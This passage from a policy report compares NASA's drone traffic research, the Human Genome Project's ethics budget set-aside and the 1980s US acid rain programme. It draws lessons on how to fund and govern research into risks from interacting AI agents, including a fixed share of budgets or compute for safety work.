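| Planned date | Product |
| --- | --- |
| February 2018 | Technical documents for exchanging data at Levels 1 and 2 |
| March 2018, then every year | A description of how the system works and who is responsible for what |
| June 2018 | Guidance on collision avoidance, communications and navigation in mixed traffic |
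| December 2018 | A prototype of the link between the FAA and service suppliers |
| August 2019 | Further guidance for large-scale emergencies |
| December 2019 | Technical documents for exchanging data at Levels 3 and 4 |

Each product needed a description of which NASA research it drew on, how mature the work was and how the FAA or drone companies would use it. This requirement is useful in a research programme because it affects how scientists design their experiments. A scientist who knows that a regulator needs a minimum safe distance between drones will design a different experiment from one who only wants to publish a paper. FAA staff could also reject an impractical idea before NASA had worked on it for years.

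The agreement had a large gap, however, because it specified what NASA would hand over but set no date for the FAA to write a rule. A funder that copies the agreement could ask the regulator to commit to something in return, such as a public response within six months of each delivery. The regulator could still reject the findings but would have to explain why.

### From the pilot programme to working services

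The FAA's pilot programme tested the design in 2019 and 2020. The first phase covered shared flight plans and airspace closures and finished in summer 2019, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA sets out next steps for UTM Pilot Program*. Under the 2016 plan, the whole pilot was due to end in April 2019. The second phase added remote identification and denser traffic.

Some problems appeared only when people had to respond to the system. When a drone left its planned route, some operators took up to two minutes to correct it, although most suppliers expected them to do so within 30 seconds. At 40 knots, the average speed in the Reno tests, a drone covers about 600 metres in 30 seconds and 2.5 kilometres in two minutes.

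The FAA then paid Johns Hopkins University to simulate how much sharing plans reduces collisions. The results depended heavily on how many drones took part, because the proportion of meetings in which both drones have shared their plans is the square of the participation rate, assuming any two drones are equally likely to meet. With 90% participation, that is 81% of meetings, but with 50% it is only 25%. Yet in 2023 the FAA did not necessarily expect drone operators to account for other drones, only for crewed aircraft and people on the ground. It acknowledged that operators therefore had no immediate incentive to use a supplier.

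ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned much of the design into an interoperability standard, F3548, in 2021. It handles two suppliers planning at the same moment without putting either in charge. A shared directory records where and when each flight will take place, and the suppliers get the details from each other. To register a plan, a supplier must show that it holds the latest version of every plan nearby. If the pharmacy's supplier registers first, the list held by the inspection company's supplier is out of date, so the directory rejects the inspection plan until that supplier has read the pharmacy's plan.

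In July 2024, the FAA authorised two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas using UTM services. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP* reported that five companies joined the first American operation and that more than 12 were taking part within a year, under an agreement the industry ran itself. This is good evidence that NASA's research produced something companies wanted to use. But the companies joined voluntarily, so their participation doesn't show much about how the system would cope with a company that gains by ignoring the agreement.

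### Identification and privacy

The police need to know who is flying a drone over an airport, but a supplier's records don't help if the pilot never used a supplier. In January 2021, the FAA published a rule requiring most drones to broadcast by radio an identifier, their position and the position of the pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the authorities can match the identifier to the owner's registration.

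Pilots objected that strangers could use the signal to find and harass them. The FAA's first proposal had worried them more, because it would also have required drones to send their data over the internet to private companies, which could have built a record of every flight. The FAA dropped this requirement. RaceDayQuads, a shop for drone-racing equipment, challenged the final rule in court and lost in 2022. The judges held that pilots generally can't expect privacy for the location of a drone they fly in the open air.

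The compromise protected privacy but made identification less useful for managing traffic, because a distant supplier cannot receive a short-range radio signal. Designers of identifiers for AI agents face a similar choice between a name that only the other party to a deal can see and a central record of every deal.

The European Union's U-space regulation, which took effect in January 2023, instead lets countries designate areas where drones must use certified suppliers. These suppliers have to provide identification over a network, information about airspace limits, flight authorisation and traffic information. This solves the participation problem within those areas, because everyone there takes part. But few countries designated any areas in the first two years, so the stronger rule at first applied almost nowhere.

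### Why the American rule took so long

Congress told the FAA in 2018 to create a faster approval process for traffic services in low-risk areas. Five years later, the FAA listed how to define "low-risk" among its unresolved questions. The FAA also had one year from the end of the pilot programme to give Congress a plan for introducing UTM. It delivered the plan in July 2023, more than two years after the last pilot flights.

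Part 108, a general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, has moved just as slowly. The FAA missed a September 2024 deadline to propose the rule and published the proposal in August 2025. It then missed the 1 February 2026 target that an executive order had set for the final version. The rule went to the White House for review on 10 July, and the FAA must by law issue it by 7 December 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Meanwhile, the FAA is extending its trials to up to eight new participants, according to AirPro News' *FAA Launches BEYOND Phase 2 to Expand Drone Integration* (2026).

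Drone companies say the delay is driving investors away. Keller Cliffton, Zipline's chief executive, told an industry event in July that regulatory uncertainty was the fastest way to stop private investment, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, replied that the department had wanted to avoid tying the industry to technology that would soon be outdated. A long government shutdown had also delayed the work.

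The hardest dispute was over who has to give way. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones. More than half of the public comments were about right of way, and the FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026 to gather more evidence on tracking devices, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. NASA's tests could measure whether a drone detects a small plane in time, but they couldn't determine whether the plane's owner should have to buy a transmitter so that other people can deliver parcels by drone. More research would probably not have settled that question, so the FAA could have opened it to public debate while NASA was still running flight tests.

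### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Drones are much easier to manage than AI agents. A drone is in one place at a time and has a known top speed, so a supplier can calculate where it could be in 30 seconds. A route, a height and a time describe its planned flight well enough for traffic management. An agent told to "get the best deal on office furniture" can't say in advance what it will do, and its owner can copy it at will.

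Most drones also have a registered owner, and the FAA both regulates American airspace and runs its traffic control. AI agents usually have no registration, and a single deal between them may involve a competition authority, a bank regulator and a privacy regulator in each of several countries. NASA knew who would receive its results, but a funder of research on AI agents would first have to find a recipient.

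The legal starting point may matter even more. NASA could do its research before wide deployment because flying drones beyond the pilot's sight was illegal without permission. This also gave companies a strong reason to help with tests that might lead to approval. Nobody needs permission to let an AI purchasing agent negotiate with a stranger's agent, so companies can deploy first and have less to gain from joining a slow series of tests.

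NASA's research also mostly concerned miscoordination. Two drone operators want to avoid a crash, so sharing their plans helps them both, whereas sellers that share their future prices might form a cartel. Even drone operators have some conflicting interests, because reserving too much airspace is safer for the operator and has no downside for it. If every operator doubled the length and width of its reservations, each would cover four times the area, and roughly a quarter as many would fit. The rules for AI agents would need to deal with such behaviour from the start.

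Some of the methods still transfer well, particularly to places with a single operator, such as an online marketplace. Agents could register large orders before placing them, so that the operator can see when a thousand agents are about to buy all the stock in the same warehouse. The operator could also send forged messages every day to check that each company's agents still reject them. ARIA's Scaling Trust Arena could adopt NASA's staged approach. It could start with a few agents and small sums, and add more agents, larger sums and hostile participants only after the previous stage had met a published target.

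## The ethics share of the Human Genome Project's budget

The Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) programme was part of the Human Genome Project, the international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. It was guaranteed a share of the project's US budget, at first about 3% and later 5%. Unlike NASA's drone researchers, it had no particular regulator to receive its findings. The programme still runs today, and its long record makes it a good test of what reserving part of a research budget can achieve.

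### Watson's promise

In October 1988, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, held a press conference on his appointment to lead genome research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. He announced that part of the budget would pay for studies of the project's effects on society. People had good reasons to worry. Eugenics had been used to justify mass sterilisation in America and had inspired the Holocaust. A cheap genetic test might also let an insurer turn away a healthy woman because she was likely to develop breast cancer.

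Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, describe how the promise became law. NIH's ethics share started at 3% and reached 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, had no such share until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989, after which the department reserved 3%. In 1993, Congress required NIH's genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" of its budget on this research.

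The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group's *A Review and Analysis of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* (2000), an official evaluation, gives the spending for the first ten years:

| Fiscal year | NIH ($ million) | Department of Energy ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1990 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1991 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 1992 | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| 1993 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 1994 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| 1995 | 5.3 | 2.1 |
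| 1996 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| 1997 | 7.0 | 2.3 |
| 1998 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| 1999 | 10.6 | 2.6 |

The Department of Energy later closed its ethics programme. NIH's genome centre, which became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997, reserved $23.5 million for ethics research in 2023, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). That was 15 times the 1990 amount, and no one had to argue for the money again each year.

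However, the legal minimum also became the normal level of spending. NHGRI spent between 5.1% and 5.4% of its research grants budget on ELSI each year from 2018 to 2021. Watson had suggested that the share could reach 10% by 1996. The sociologist Troy Duster, who briefly chaired the programme's advisory group that year, asked, "What about 50:50?"

### How the programme chose projects

NIH published a list of topics, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, and testing for diseases that have no treatment. Researchers then proposed their own projects. If a lawyer applied to study whether employers were testing job applicants' genes, staff checked that the project fitted the programme and outside experts scored it. The genome centre's advisory council reviewed the scores, and the director made the final decision.

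These proposals consistently scored lower than other NIH applications. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group suggested that a project combining genetics, law and sociology had to satisfy specialists in all three, and NIH assembled a different panel for each round. The long application form suited large medical studies and probably discouraged philosophers and lawyers who needed only a little money. The group recommended a permanent panel, and grants of less than $50,000 a year with a 15-page limit on the project description. A funder of research on collusion between AI agents would face the same difficulty in reviewing proposals, since a good project might need an economist, a computer scientist and a competition lawyer.

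Waiting for researchers to submit proposals also left gaps. Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, found that the early programme had paid for only one study of how genome research was changing science itself, a $100,000 grant on links between universities and industry. Yet a dispute over gene patents was the project's first major policy problem, and it contributed to Watson's resignation. A funder can fill such gaps by commissioning work. In 2023, NHGRI spent 22% of its ELSI money on projects it had initiated and 71% on researchers' proposals for research and training.

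### What the money produced

The clearest result of the set-aside is a field of research. *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) reports that NIH suddenly became the world's largest public funder of bioethics research. By the end of 1999, the two agencies had supported more than 285 projects, and scholars in the field have since produced thousands of articles and books. Other governments copied the set-aside. In 2001, the Dutch government reserved 4% of a €189 million genomics budget for research on its social aspects, and Norwegian programmes in biotechnology and nanotechnology have reserved 2% to 5%.

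Some of the research also changed medical practice. ELSI-funded teams studying cancer genetics developed guidance on follow-up care for people with an inherited risk of cancer. The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group judged that, without the teams' work, this guidance would almost certainly not have existed or would have been less carefully thought through.

However, the programme's studies of cystic fibrosis testing came too late to influence whether widespread testing went ahead. The gene for the disease had been found before the project began, and doctors disagreed about whether to offer everyone a test for carrying it. The programme gave eight institutions a total of $1 million to study how best to offer the test, but they started work only in 1992. By early 1993, the test was much cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate had subsided. The studies could still improve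 counselling for patients.

### How much credit it deserves for the 2008 law

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums, and employers from using it to hire or fire people. It does not cover life insurance. NHGRI claims that ELSI research "contributed momentum" to the law, and Dolan and colleagues list the law among the ELSI programme's concrete results. But NHGRI funds the programme, Dolan works at a centre the programme funds, and neither source shows which study changed which part of the law.

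The research could plausibly have influenced the law. In 1991, the programme's advisers set up a task force on genetics and insurance, whose recommendations reached the White House team working on health reform. The resulting bill failed, but a 1996 law stopped group health plans from treating a genetic test result as a pre-existing condition in someone without the disease. The Department of Energy also paid for a model privacy law that influenced several states. When Congress passed the 2008 act, it cited the wide variation between state laws as one reason for a national law.

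There are also reasons to doubt that the research was decisive. Members of Congress had their own worries about genetic discrimination. The act's findings mention forced sterilisation, sickle-cell screening in the 1970s and a court case over genetic testing at a government laboratory, but no ELSI study. The first version of the bill dates from 1995, so any momentum from the research took 13 years to lead to a law.

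Research on how often discrimination happened did not clearly support a law either. Lapham, Kozma and Weiss surveyed 332 members of genetic support groups in 1996, and 22% believed that an insurer had refused them or a relative health cover because of a genetic condition. People who have been refused cover may be more likely to join a support group, and some respondents may have been wrong about the insurer's reasons. Four years later, Hall and Rich found almost no well-documented cases of health insurers using genetic test results against healthy people. Congress may have acted mainly because fear of discrimination was keeping people from taking useful tests.

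There is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme supplied ideas and draft rules in the 1990s, but only weak evidence that Congress needed it to pass the 2008 law. Better records would have helped, but neither agency had an effective way to track what researchers published after their grants ended, when most results appear. A funder of multi-agent research could ask grantees for short reports three and five years after a project ends, and ask regulators which findings they had used.

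### No route to policy and little independence

One of the programme's stated purposes was to help develop policy recommendations, according to NHGRI's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*. Hanna argued that the programme's basic flaw was that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to people who did. A House of Representatives committee reached much the same conclusion in 1992.

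The programme's working group of seven experts could give advice but had no authority to enforce it, so the advice was easy to turn down. In April 1991, the group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, to make three changes to its rules on disability. The commission responded but adopted none of them. However, in 1995 it issued guidance that covered some genetic discrimination, so the advice may have had a delayed effect.

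The director of the genome centre could dismiss the working group's members at will. In 1996, the director, Francis Collins, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on genetics and behaviour, and its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. Collins denied silencing the group but said it needed some limits because it was not an independent commission. He and a Department of Energy official then commissioned an outside review, which found the group's mandate too broad for any single body. The remaining members resigned, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

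Critics also thought that paying ethicists from the genome budget would make them reluctant to criticise the project. Watson's own remarks gave this view some support. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked." Andrews reported him saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She was not a neutral witness, because she had left after a bitter dispute, and Hanna reports that people who worked closely with Watson thought he sincerely believed in the research.

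The programme's defenders reply that a national commission, the obvious alternative, would have had its own problems. Eric Juengst, a former director, called the programme an "un-commission". Any US scholar could compete for its money, and its research continued alongside the science, whereas a commission usually closes after it reports. A commission would also have had little research to draw on, because almost nobody had studied the social effects of new technologies in this way before.

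Dolan and colleagues agree that agencies outside NIH should make national policy. But they think it would be a mistake to require every ELSI programme to show a direct effect on policy, and they want funders to state clearly who is responsible for passing on the results. The US health department later created advisory committees on genetics. One committee's report, which used ELSI research, became part of the evidence in the 2013 Supreme Court case that ended patents on naturally occurring genes. This supports both the critics and the defenders, because the research had more influence once somebody had the job of using it.

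The defence is less convincing on independence. Congress guaranteed the total amount but not the money for any particular project, and the director still had the final say on each grant. Under a set-aside, a researcher who annoys the funder can still lose funding even though the field's budget is protected. An AI agency that reserved money for studying the risks of its own programmes could reduce this problem by letting a separate body choose the projects.

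### Why a percentage reaches less of AI

A set-aside works best when one public budget pays for most of a technology's development. This was mostly true of genome sequencing until 1998, when a private company, Celera, began competing with the public project. The 5% that Congress set aside for ethics did not apply to Celera's spending.

Private companies pay for most AI research. To use invented numbers, suppose a government spends $3 billion a year on AI research and companies spend $97 billion. Reserving 5% of the public money would provide $150 million, or 0.15% of all spending. Reserving 5% of the total would take $5 billion, more than the government's whole AI research budget. The $150 million would still be useful, but it would grow only when public spending did, so it would not keep pace with the technology.

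A set-aside makes more sense inside a public programme that is creating new capabilities. Five per cent of Scaling Trust's £49.8 million would be about £2.5 million, roughly enough for three of the largest grants in the joint call. An outside team could use the money to study whether the programme's private contracts help sellers collude. The same rule would suit DICE, though outsiders couldn't check the percentage while DARPA keeps the budget secret.

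Deciding what counts as safety research is also harder in AI. The genome project's reviewers could usually tell a study of insurance law from one of gene sequencing, but DARPA's work on keeping agents in their roles is research on both control and capability. A company that had to spend a fixed share of its budget on safety could meet the target by relabelling work it already does to make its products reliable.

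### Proposals for a fixed safety share

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) made the best-known proposal in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Because it includes companies, the proposal would cover far more research spending than a set-aside of public funds. They estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, so spending a third of budgets on it would be a very large increase.

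They base the figure on the size of the risks, without calculating how much money the research could use well. Their list of research areas includes oversight, robustness and testing for dangerous capabilities, but has no separate heading for interacting agents. Funders could therefore meet the target and still neglect multi-agent risks, unless they reserved part of the third for research on those risks.

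Voluntary shares are easy to abandon. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the research team within a year, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share. The genome centre could not quietly drop its share after 1993, because Congress had written the 5% into law.

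The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed that companies devote minimum shares of their computing power to safety research that outsiders can see. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses a mathematical model to examine where that computing power should come from. Taking it from capability research slows AI development and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged. Which option hurts customers less depends largely on how much they would gain once development finished and freed computing power for them.

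In Gan's model, committing to a constant share in advance has little downside unless safety work also advances capability, which much of it does. The model also implies that safety should get a larger share early on, because early knowledge reduces more of the later danger. But a fixed percentage of a growing budget provides the least money at the start. The ELSI programme had only $1.5 million in its first year, when its researchers had the most to learn. A funder could avoid this by setting a minimum sum for the first few years and switching to a percentage once that would provide more.

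It is unclear whether any government has adopted a fixed safety share for AI since 2024. The British programmes described earlier have fixed sums, and the share that Kraprayoon suggested for US agencies is only a proposal. To make companies contribute, a government would have to require them to do safety research or charge them for it. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund it. Such a tax would avoid arguments over which of a company's projects count as safety, and a public body could spend the money on research into failures that involve several companies' agents.

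## The US acid rain research programme of the 1980s

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) in 1980 and gave it ten years to find out what acid rain was damaging and recommend what to do about it. Unlike the ELSI programme, NAPAP had an obvious recipient for its findings. But Congress passed a law to control acid rain in 1990, before the final assessment came out. NAPAP has become the standard example for people who argue that governments fund research to avoid regulating.

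### Who ran it and what it cost

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, mostly from coal-burning power stations and vehicles, turn into acids in the air. The acids can fall hundreds of miles away. By 1980, fish were disappearing from lakes in the north-eastern United States and eastern Canada, and many scientists suspected power stations in the Midwest. Controls were politically difficult because electricity customers in Ohio would have to pay for healthier lakes in New York.

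Twelve federal agencies belonged to the programme, according to GAO's *Acid Rain* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors. Five of them paid for nearly all the research, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone paid about 60%. Annual spending rose from $17 million in 1982 to $86 million in 1987, and estimates of the ten-year total range from $500 million to $570 million. Seven groups of scientists studied how the pollution formed, travelled and affected lakes, forests, crops and buildings.

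At first, an executive director coordinated the agencies by consensus, and no single person could direct the research. In 1985, the agencies hired J. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist from the timber company Weyerhaeuser, and gave him more power. Some staff told the auditors that this had given the research needed focus, while others said Kulp's office had become a bottleneck.

NAPAP had planned to publish assessments for policymakers in 1985, 1987 and 1989, but Kulp held back the first one to rewrite it. Pielke and Betsill (1997), in *Policy for science for policy*, report that NAPAP also disbanded the group meant to compare policy options. By then it had spent $6.7 million on assessments, about 5% of its budget up to 1985. It also cut back its legally required economic research because officials thought the money would do more good in the natural sciences.

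### The 1987 summary

NAPAP finally released its first assessment in September 1987. It consisted of three large scientific volumes, drawn from about 1,000 papers, and a summary. Environmental groups did not criticise the scientific volumes but said the summary distorted them. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) called it "political propaganda", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Report on Acid Rain Hotly Disputed*.

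Roberts (1987) reported in *Federal report on acid rain draws criticism* that the summary gave the impression there was little to worry about. The summary concluded that acid rain had little or no effect on crops and forests and had acidified only a few lakes, and that lakes in the Northeast were unlikely to become much more acidic.

NAPAP's conclusion about lakes depended on how it defined damage. Scientists measure acidity on the pH scale, where each whole step down means ten times as much acid. NAPAP treated a lake as damaged if its pH was below 5, although earlier studies had found harm to wildlife below 6. Schindler (1992), in *A View of NAPAP from North of the Border*, compares this with an experiment in which his team lowered the pH of a Canadian lake from 6.5 to 5.05. The lake became about 28 times as acidic and lost roughly a third of its species, yet NAPAP would have classified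 it as undamaged. Under the same threshold, a bog lake that had always been acidic could have counted as damaged.

The summary also left out evidence that lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York had become more acidic during the twentieth century, though scientists had already presented it at international meetings. Canada's environment minister dismissed NAPAP's work as "voodoo science".

Neither Canada nor Schindler was neutral, since Canada wanted the United States to cut cross-border pollution and Schindler was one of the report's leading critics. But Anthony Janetos, who managed acid rain research at the EPA, also thought that the assessment had damaged NAPAP's credibility "nearly beyond repair". In *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*, Janetos writes that the director, Kulp, had added his own political conclusions without peer review. Kulp resigned, and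 a NAPAP representative later retracted the summary at a congressional hearing.

Kulp had a reasonable case for doing the research. In *Acid Rain*, he points out that scientists had very little data when concern began to grow in the 1970s. NAPAP's later work also supported what the summary said about crops, but the summary's treatment of lakes was much harder to defend.

### What the research found

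The next director, James Mahoney, opened the results to outside review, and NAPAP adopted the stricter threshold of pH 6 for harm to wildlife. The final report was more than 6,000 pages long.

Some findings were inconvenient for each side. *No Pap* (1990), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reported that only 4% of the lakes in NAPAP's sample were acidic, fewer than some environmentalists had claimed. But industrial pollution had caused most of the acidity in eastern lakes and streams, a link that coal and oil companies had disputed.

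Some areas also had serious damage that the 4% figure did not show. Researchers studied the fossils of tiny algae in the mud of Adirondack lakes. Different species live at different levels of acidity, so the fossils in each layer of mud show how acidic the water was when the layer formed. About 40% of the lakes had a pH below 6, and most of those had become more acidic in the twentieth century. The timing matched the rise in acid rain better than it matched changes in land use around the lakes.

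In less than 20 years, brook trout had disappeared from 32% of the Adirondack lakes where they once lived. Acid rain could account for only about a third of all the fish populations lost in the region. Other causes included new species and changes in fish stocking, so cutting pollution would not have brought back all the fish.

The evidence on forests was weaker, partly because NAPAP's main forest programme began only in 1985. Red spruce was dying at high altitudes, where trees receive more acid, and pollution was a likely contributor. There was less reason to blame acid rain for slower growth elsewhere. *Contributions of Acid Rain Research to the Forest Science-Policy Interface* (Peterson and Shriner, 2004) reports that most researchers close to the data came to see drought as the largest cause.

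NAPAP found no evidence that acid rain harmed crops, though ground-level ozone might. It found that acid speeds up the decay of buildings, but the cost was hard to estimate because researchers had measured how fast materials corroded without studying what makes owners decide to repaint or replace them.

In its final draft, NAPAP called acid rain a long-term problem that required pollution controls, but not an environmental crisis. Both supporters and critics of steep pollution cuts embraced the draft, according to the Bangor Daily News' *10-year study says acid rain a problem, but not a disaster*. This might mean that the draft was fair, or that each side could quote the parts it liked, a criticism the policy scholars Herrick and Jamieson later made of NAPAP's findings.

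### How Congress acted first

President George H. W. Bush proposed acid rain controls in 1989. Both houses of Congress had passed versions of the bill by the end of May 1990, and Bush signed it as the Clean Air Act Amendments in November. NAPAP published its final assessment in 1991, and one congressional staff member called it "totally irrelevant" to the law.

That is an exaggeration, because legislators could learn about many of the findings from drafts, meetings and the press. Reason magazine, for instance, described them in its June 1990 issue. But legislators didn't have a finished comparison of their options when they needed one. Pielke and Betsill cite a former head of one of NAPAP's agencies, who said the Bush administration was in no hurry to publish the report because it did not support every part of the administration's plan.

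The law aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. It gave power companies a limited number of allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions, and let the companies trade them. Suppose two power stations must each cut 1,000 tons. The first can do so for $150 a ton and the second for $600 a ton, so the total cost is $750,000. If the first instead cuts 2,000 tons and sells its spare allowances to the second, the same total reduction costs $300,000.

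Emissions trading works well only if it doesn't matter much which power station cuts its emissions. NAPAP spent millions of dollars on the Regional Acid Deposition Model, a computer model of how emissions from each area affect acid rain elsewhere, and finished developing it two years late, according to GAO's *Air Pollution* (1989). Schindler argues that the model added little to the 1983 conclusion of a National Academy of Sciences committee that local differences were unimportant when managing pollution across a large region.

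### Whether the research delayed the law

Critics can point out that other governments acted on much the same evidence. In 1985, Canada and 17 European countries signed an agreement to cut sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 levels, but the United States did not. In January 1981, the outgoing head of the EPA had said there was enough evidence that American pollution was causing substantial damage in Canada, and that the government could deal with it under existing law. The Reagan administration instead increased research spending. Schindler recalls that officials used the slogan "not enough is known" to justify both generous grants and the lack of emission controls.

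He also argues that NAPAP's findings changed few of the predictions that reputable scientists had made in the 1970s. If he is right, ten more years of research did little to help legislators decide whether to cut emissions, although it could still help them decide how far to cut.

But Congress probably would not have acted much sooner without NAPAP. Reagan had promised less regulation, and legislators from coal states opposed controls. The Democratic leader in the Senate, Robert Byrd, came from West Virginia, a major coal producer. In 1989, Bush replaced Reagan, and Byrd was replaced by George Mitchell of Maine, a state that wanted controls. The law moved quickly after that, even though NAPAP hadn't finished its assessment. NAPAP was therefore probably not the main cause of the delay, though it seems to have given opponents a respectable excuse for it.

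A law can make this excuse harder to use, as one did for the ozone layer. In 1977, Congress required the EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger the public. The EPA concluded in 1980 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were dangerous, but it failed to act on their remaining uses. NRDC sued in 1984, and the EPA settled the following year by agreeing to do more research and support international negotiations. Pielke and Betsill think this legal duty helped bring the United States into the 1987 treaty that limited the gases.

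The 1980 acid rain law asked for recommendations but did not specify what finding would require the government to act. A rule that did so would have faced stronger opposition than a similar rule on chlorofluorocarbons, because a few companies made most of those chemicals and found substitutes. It would still have forced officials to argue about whether the evidence met a stated test, instead of saying only that more research would be useful.

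### Scientists' questions and legislators' questions

Scientists mostly wanted to understand how acid affected water, soil and trees, but officials needed to know how many lakes it had damaged, whether the damage would get worse, and how much pollution the lakes could tolerate. NAPAP did not begin surveying the extent of damage to lakes until the mid-1980s.

Janetos blames the order in which NAPAP funded its work. The programme started with emissions from the chimney, then studied the air and finally the ground, so atmospheric scientists received most of the early money. That order makes sense for explaining acid rain, but ecological studies take longer because trees and fish respond slowly, so they needed to start at the same time as the atmospheric work or earlier. Most of the technical detail from the atmospheric research never played a significant part in the debate over emissions trading.

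Large budgets didn't guarantee useful experiments. Schindler's group set up an experiment to acidify a wetland for less than $50,000, partly by using a rubbish tractor to power the pumps, and ran it for less than $100,000 a year. NAPAP spent much more on a similar project but cancelled the project's budget after a few months. Schindler was defending his own style of research, but his example is still a good argument for funding some small, long studies alongside the large surveys.

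### What the programme left behind

The Scientist's *Confronting Acid Rain* takes a more favourable view of the same decade, presenting NAPAP as an example of science and government working together to produce good policy. The strongest evidence for this view is the programme's monitoring. NAPAP helped expand a national network of stations that measure acid in rain and snow, and the network outlived the original programme. NAPAP's survey of lakes and streams also gave researchers a baseline for checking whether the 1990 law worked. Peterson and Shriner cite a later study that used such monitoring data to show a large, widespread fall in the sulphur reaching the ground in rain.

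The trading system itself depended more on emissions data from power station chimneys. The 1990 law required power stations to fit devices that measured these emissions, and regulators used the readings to check that each company had enough allowances. NAPAP's monitoring could show whether lower emissions were helping lakes and forests, which the chimney readings could not.

Even this legacy was incomplete, because by the early 1990s agencies had moved money from several forest monitoring networks to newer interests, and they did not repeat the lake surveys in a way that would reliably detect change. Congress kept NAPAP going after 1990, though, to evaluate the law. A funder that wants this kind of evidence could set aside money for monitoring before a programme begins, when there is less competition for funds.

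NAPAP also improved how some agencies did research. Seventeen scientists reviewed the draft of its first major forest report, and the authors explained in a 60-page document how they had dealt with every comment. Peterson and Shriner, who worked for the US Forest Service, say that the agency later adopted similar methods. This kind of review was slow, but it would have caught many of the problems with the 1987 summary.

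### The benefits of the cuts and the cost of waiting

The law cost less and produced larger benefits than many people expected. Critics had warned that controls could cost as much as $5 billion a year. In 2005, economists Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated that the acid rain programme would cost about $3 billion in 2010 and bring benefits worth $122 billion that year. Most of the benefits came from fewer deaths and illnesses, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that damage the lungs and heart.

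NAPAP largely missed the health effects of fine particles. Its health research concentrated on whether acidic water would dissolve metals from pipes, which turned out to be mostly a hypothetical problem. The omission is understandable, because much of the best evidence on fine particles appeared only after the law had passed. But it meant that a decade of debate about whether emissions cuts were worth the money mostly left out their largest benefit.

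Lakes recovered more slowly. NAPAP (2011) concluded that the cuts in power station emissions under the 1990 law were not enough for full recovery in the most sensitive areas, or even to prevent further acidification there. One reason is that the law did much less to reduce nitrogen emissions than sulphur emissions.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of what the delay cost, which depends on when Congress would otherwise have acted and what law it would have passed. As a rough illustration, if an earlier law had produced only a tenth of the net benefit that Chestnut and Mills estimated for 2010, each year of delay would have cost about $12 billion, far more than NAPAP spent in its first decade. But an earlier law might have been less efficient. A leading bill in 1983 would have required the 50 largest sources of sulphur dioxide to install cleaning equipment, even where they could have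 cut emissions more cheaply by burning different coal.

### What the review board recommended

In 1989, the EPA set up an Oversight Review Board because it expected NAPAP to fall short. The board's chair, the economist Milton Russell, considered the programme "only partially successful", according to the summary of his article *NAPAP*. Pielke and Betsill quote the main criticisms from the board's 1991 report.

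The board found that NAPAP had come to base its priorities on scientific interests, when it should have based them on the needs of the assessment. For example, NAPAP had paid too little attention to how the timing of controls would affect the economy and the environment, so it would have been little help to a legislator choosing between emission cuts in five years and cuts in ten. A programme on AI pricing agents could avoid this by comparing possible rules from its first year and updating the comparison as results come in. Such rules might include a duty to monitor prices or a limit on how many sellers may use the same model.

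The board also thought assessment had started too late and received too little money, certainly less than 10% of the total. Russell argued that findings are useful to decision makers only if someone also explains what they imply for each option. This is a separate job from research and needs its own staff and deadlines. In 1987, GAO had already recommended hiring a deputy director for assessments.

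The board's broadest lesson was that a programme like NAPAP is more than a science programme, even if scientists do most of the work. Congress had funded NAPAP to get help with a decision, and good science was only a means of providing that help.

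## Whether to fund research first or regulate first

NAPAP shows how research can become an excuse for not acting, but a government that regulates before it understands a problem can also do harm. Choosing between them is especially hard when the problem is interacting AI agents, because their failures are difficult to define in a rule and companies hold most of the evidence researchers would need to define them better.

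### The case for research first

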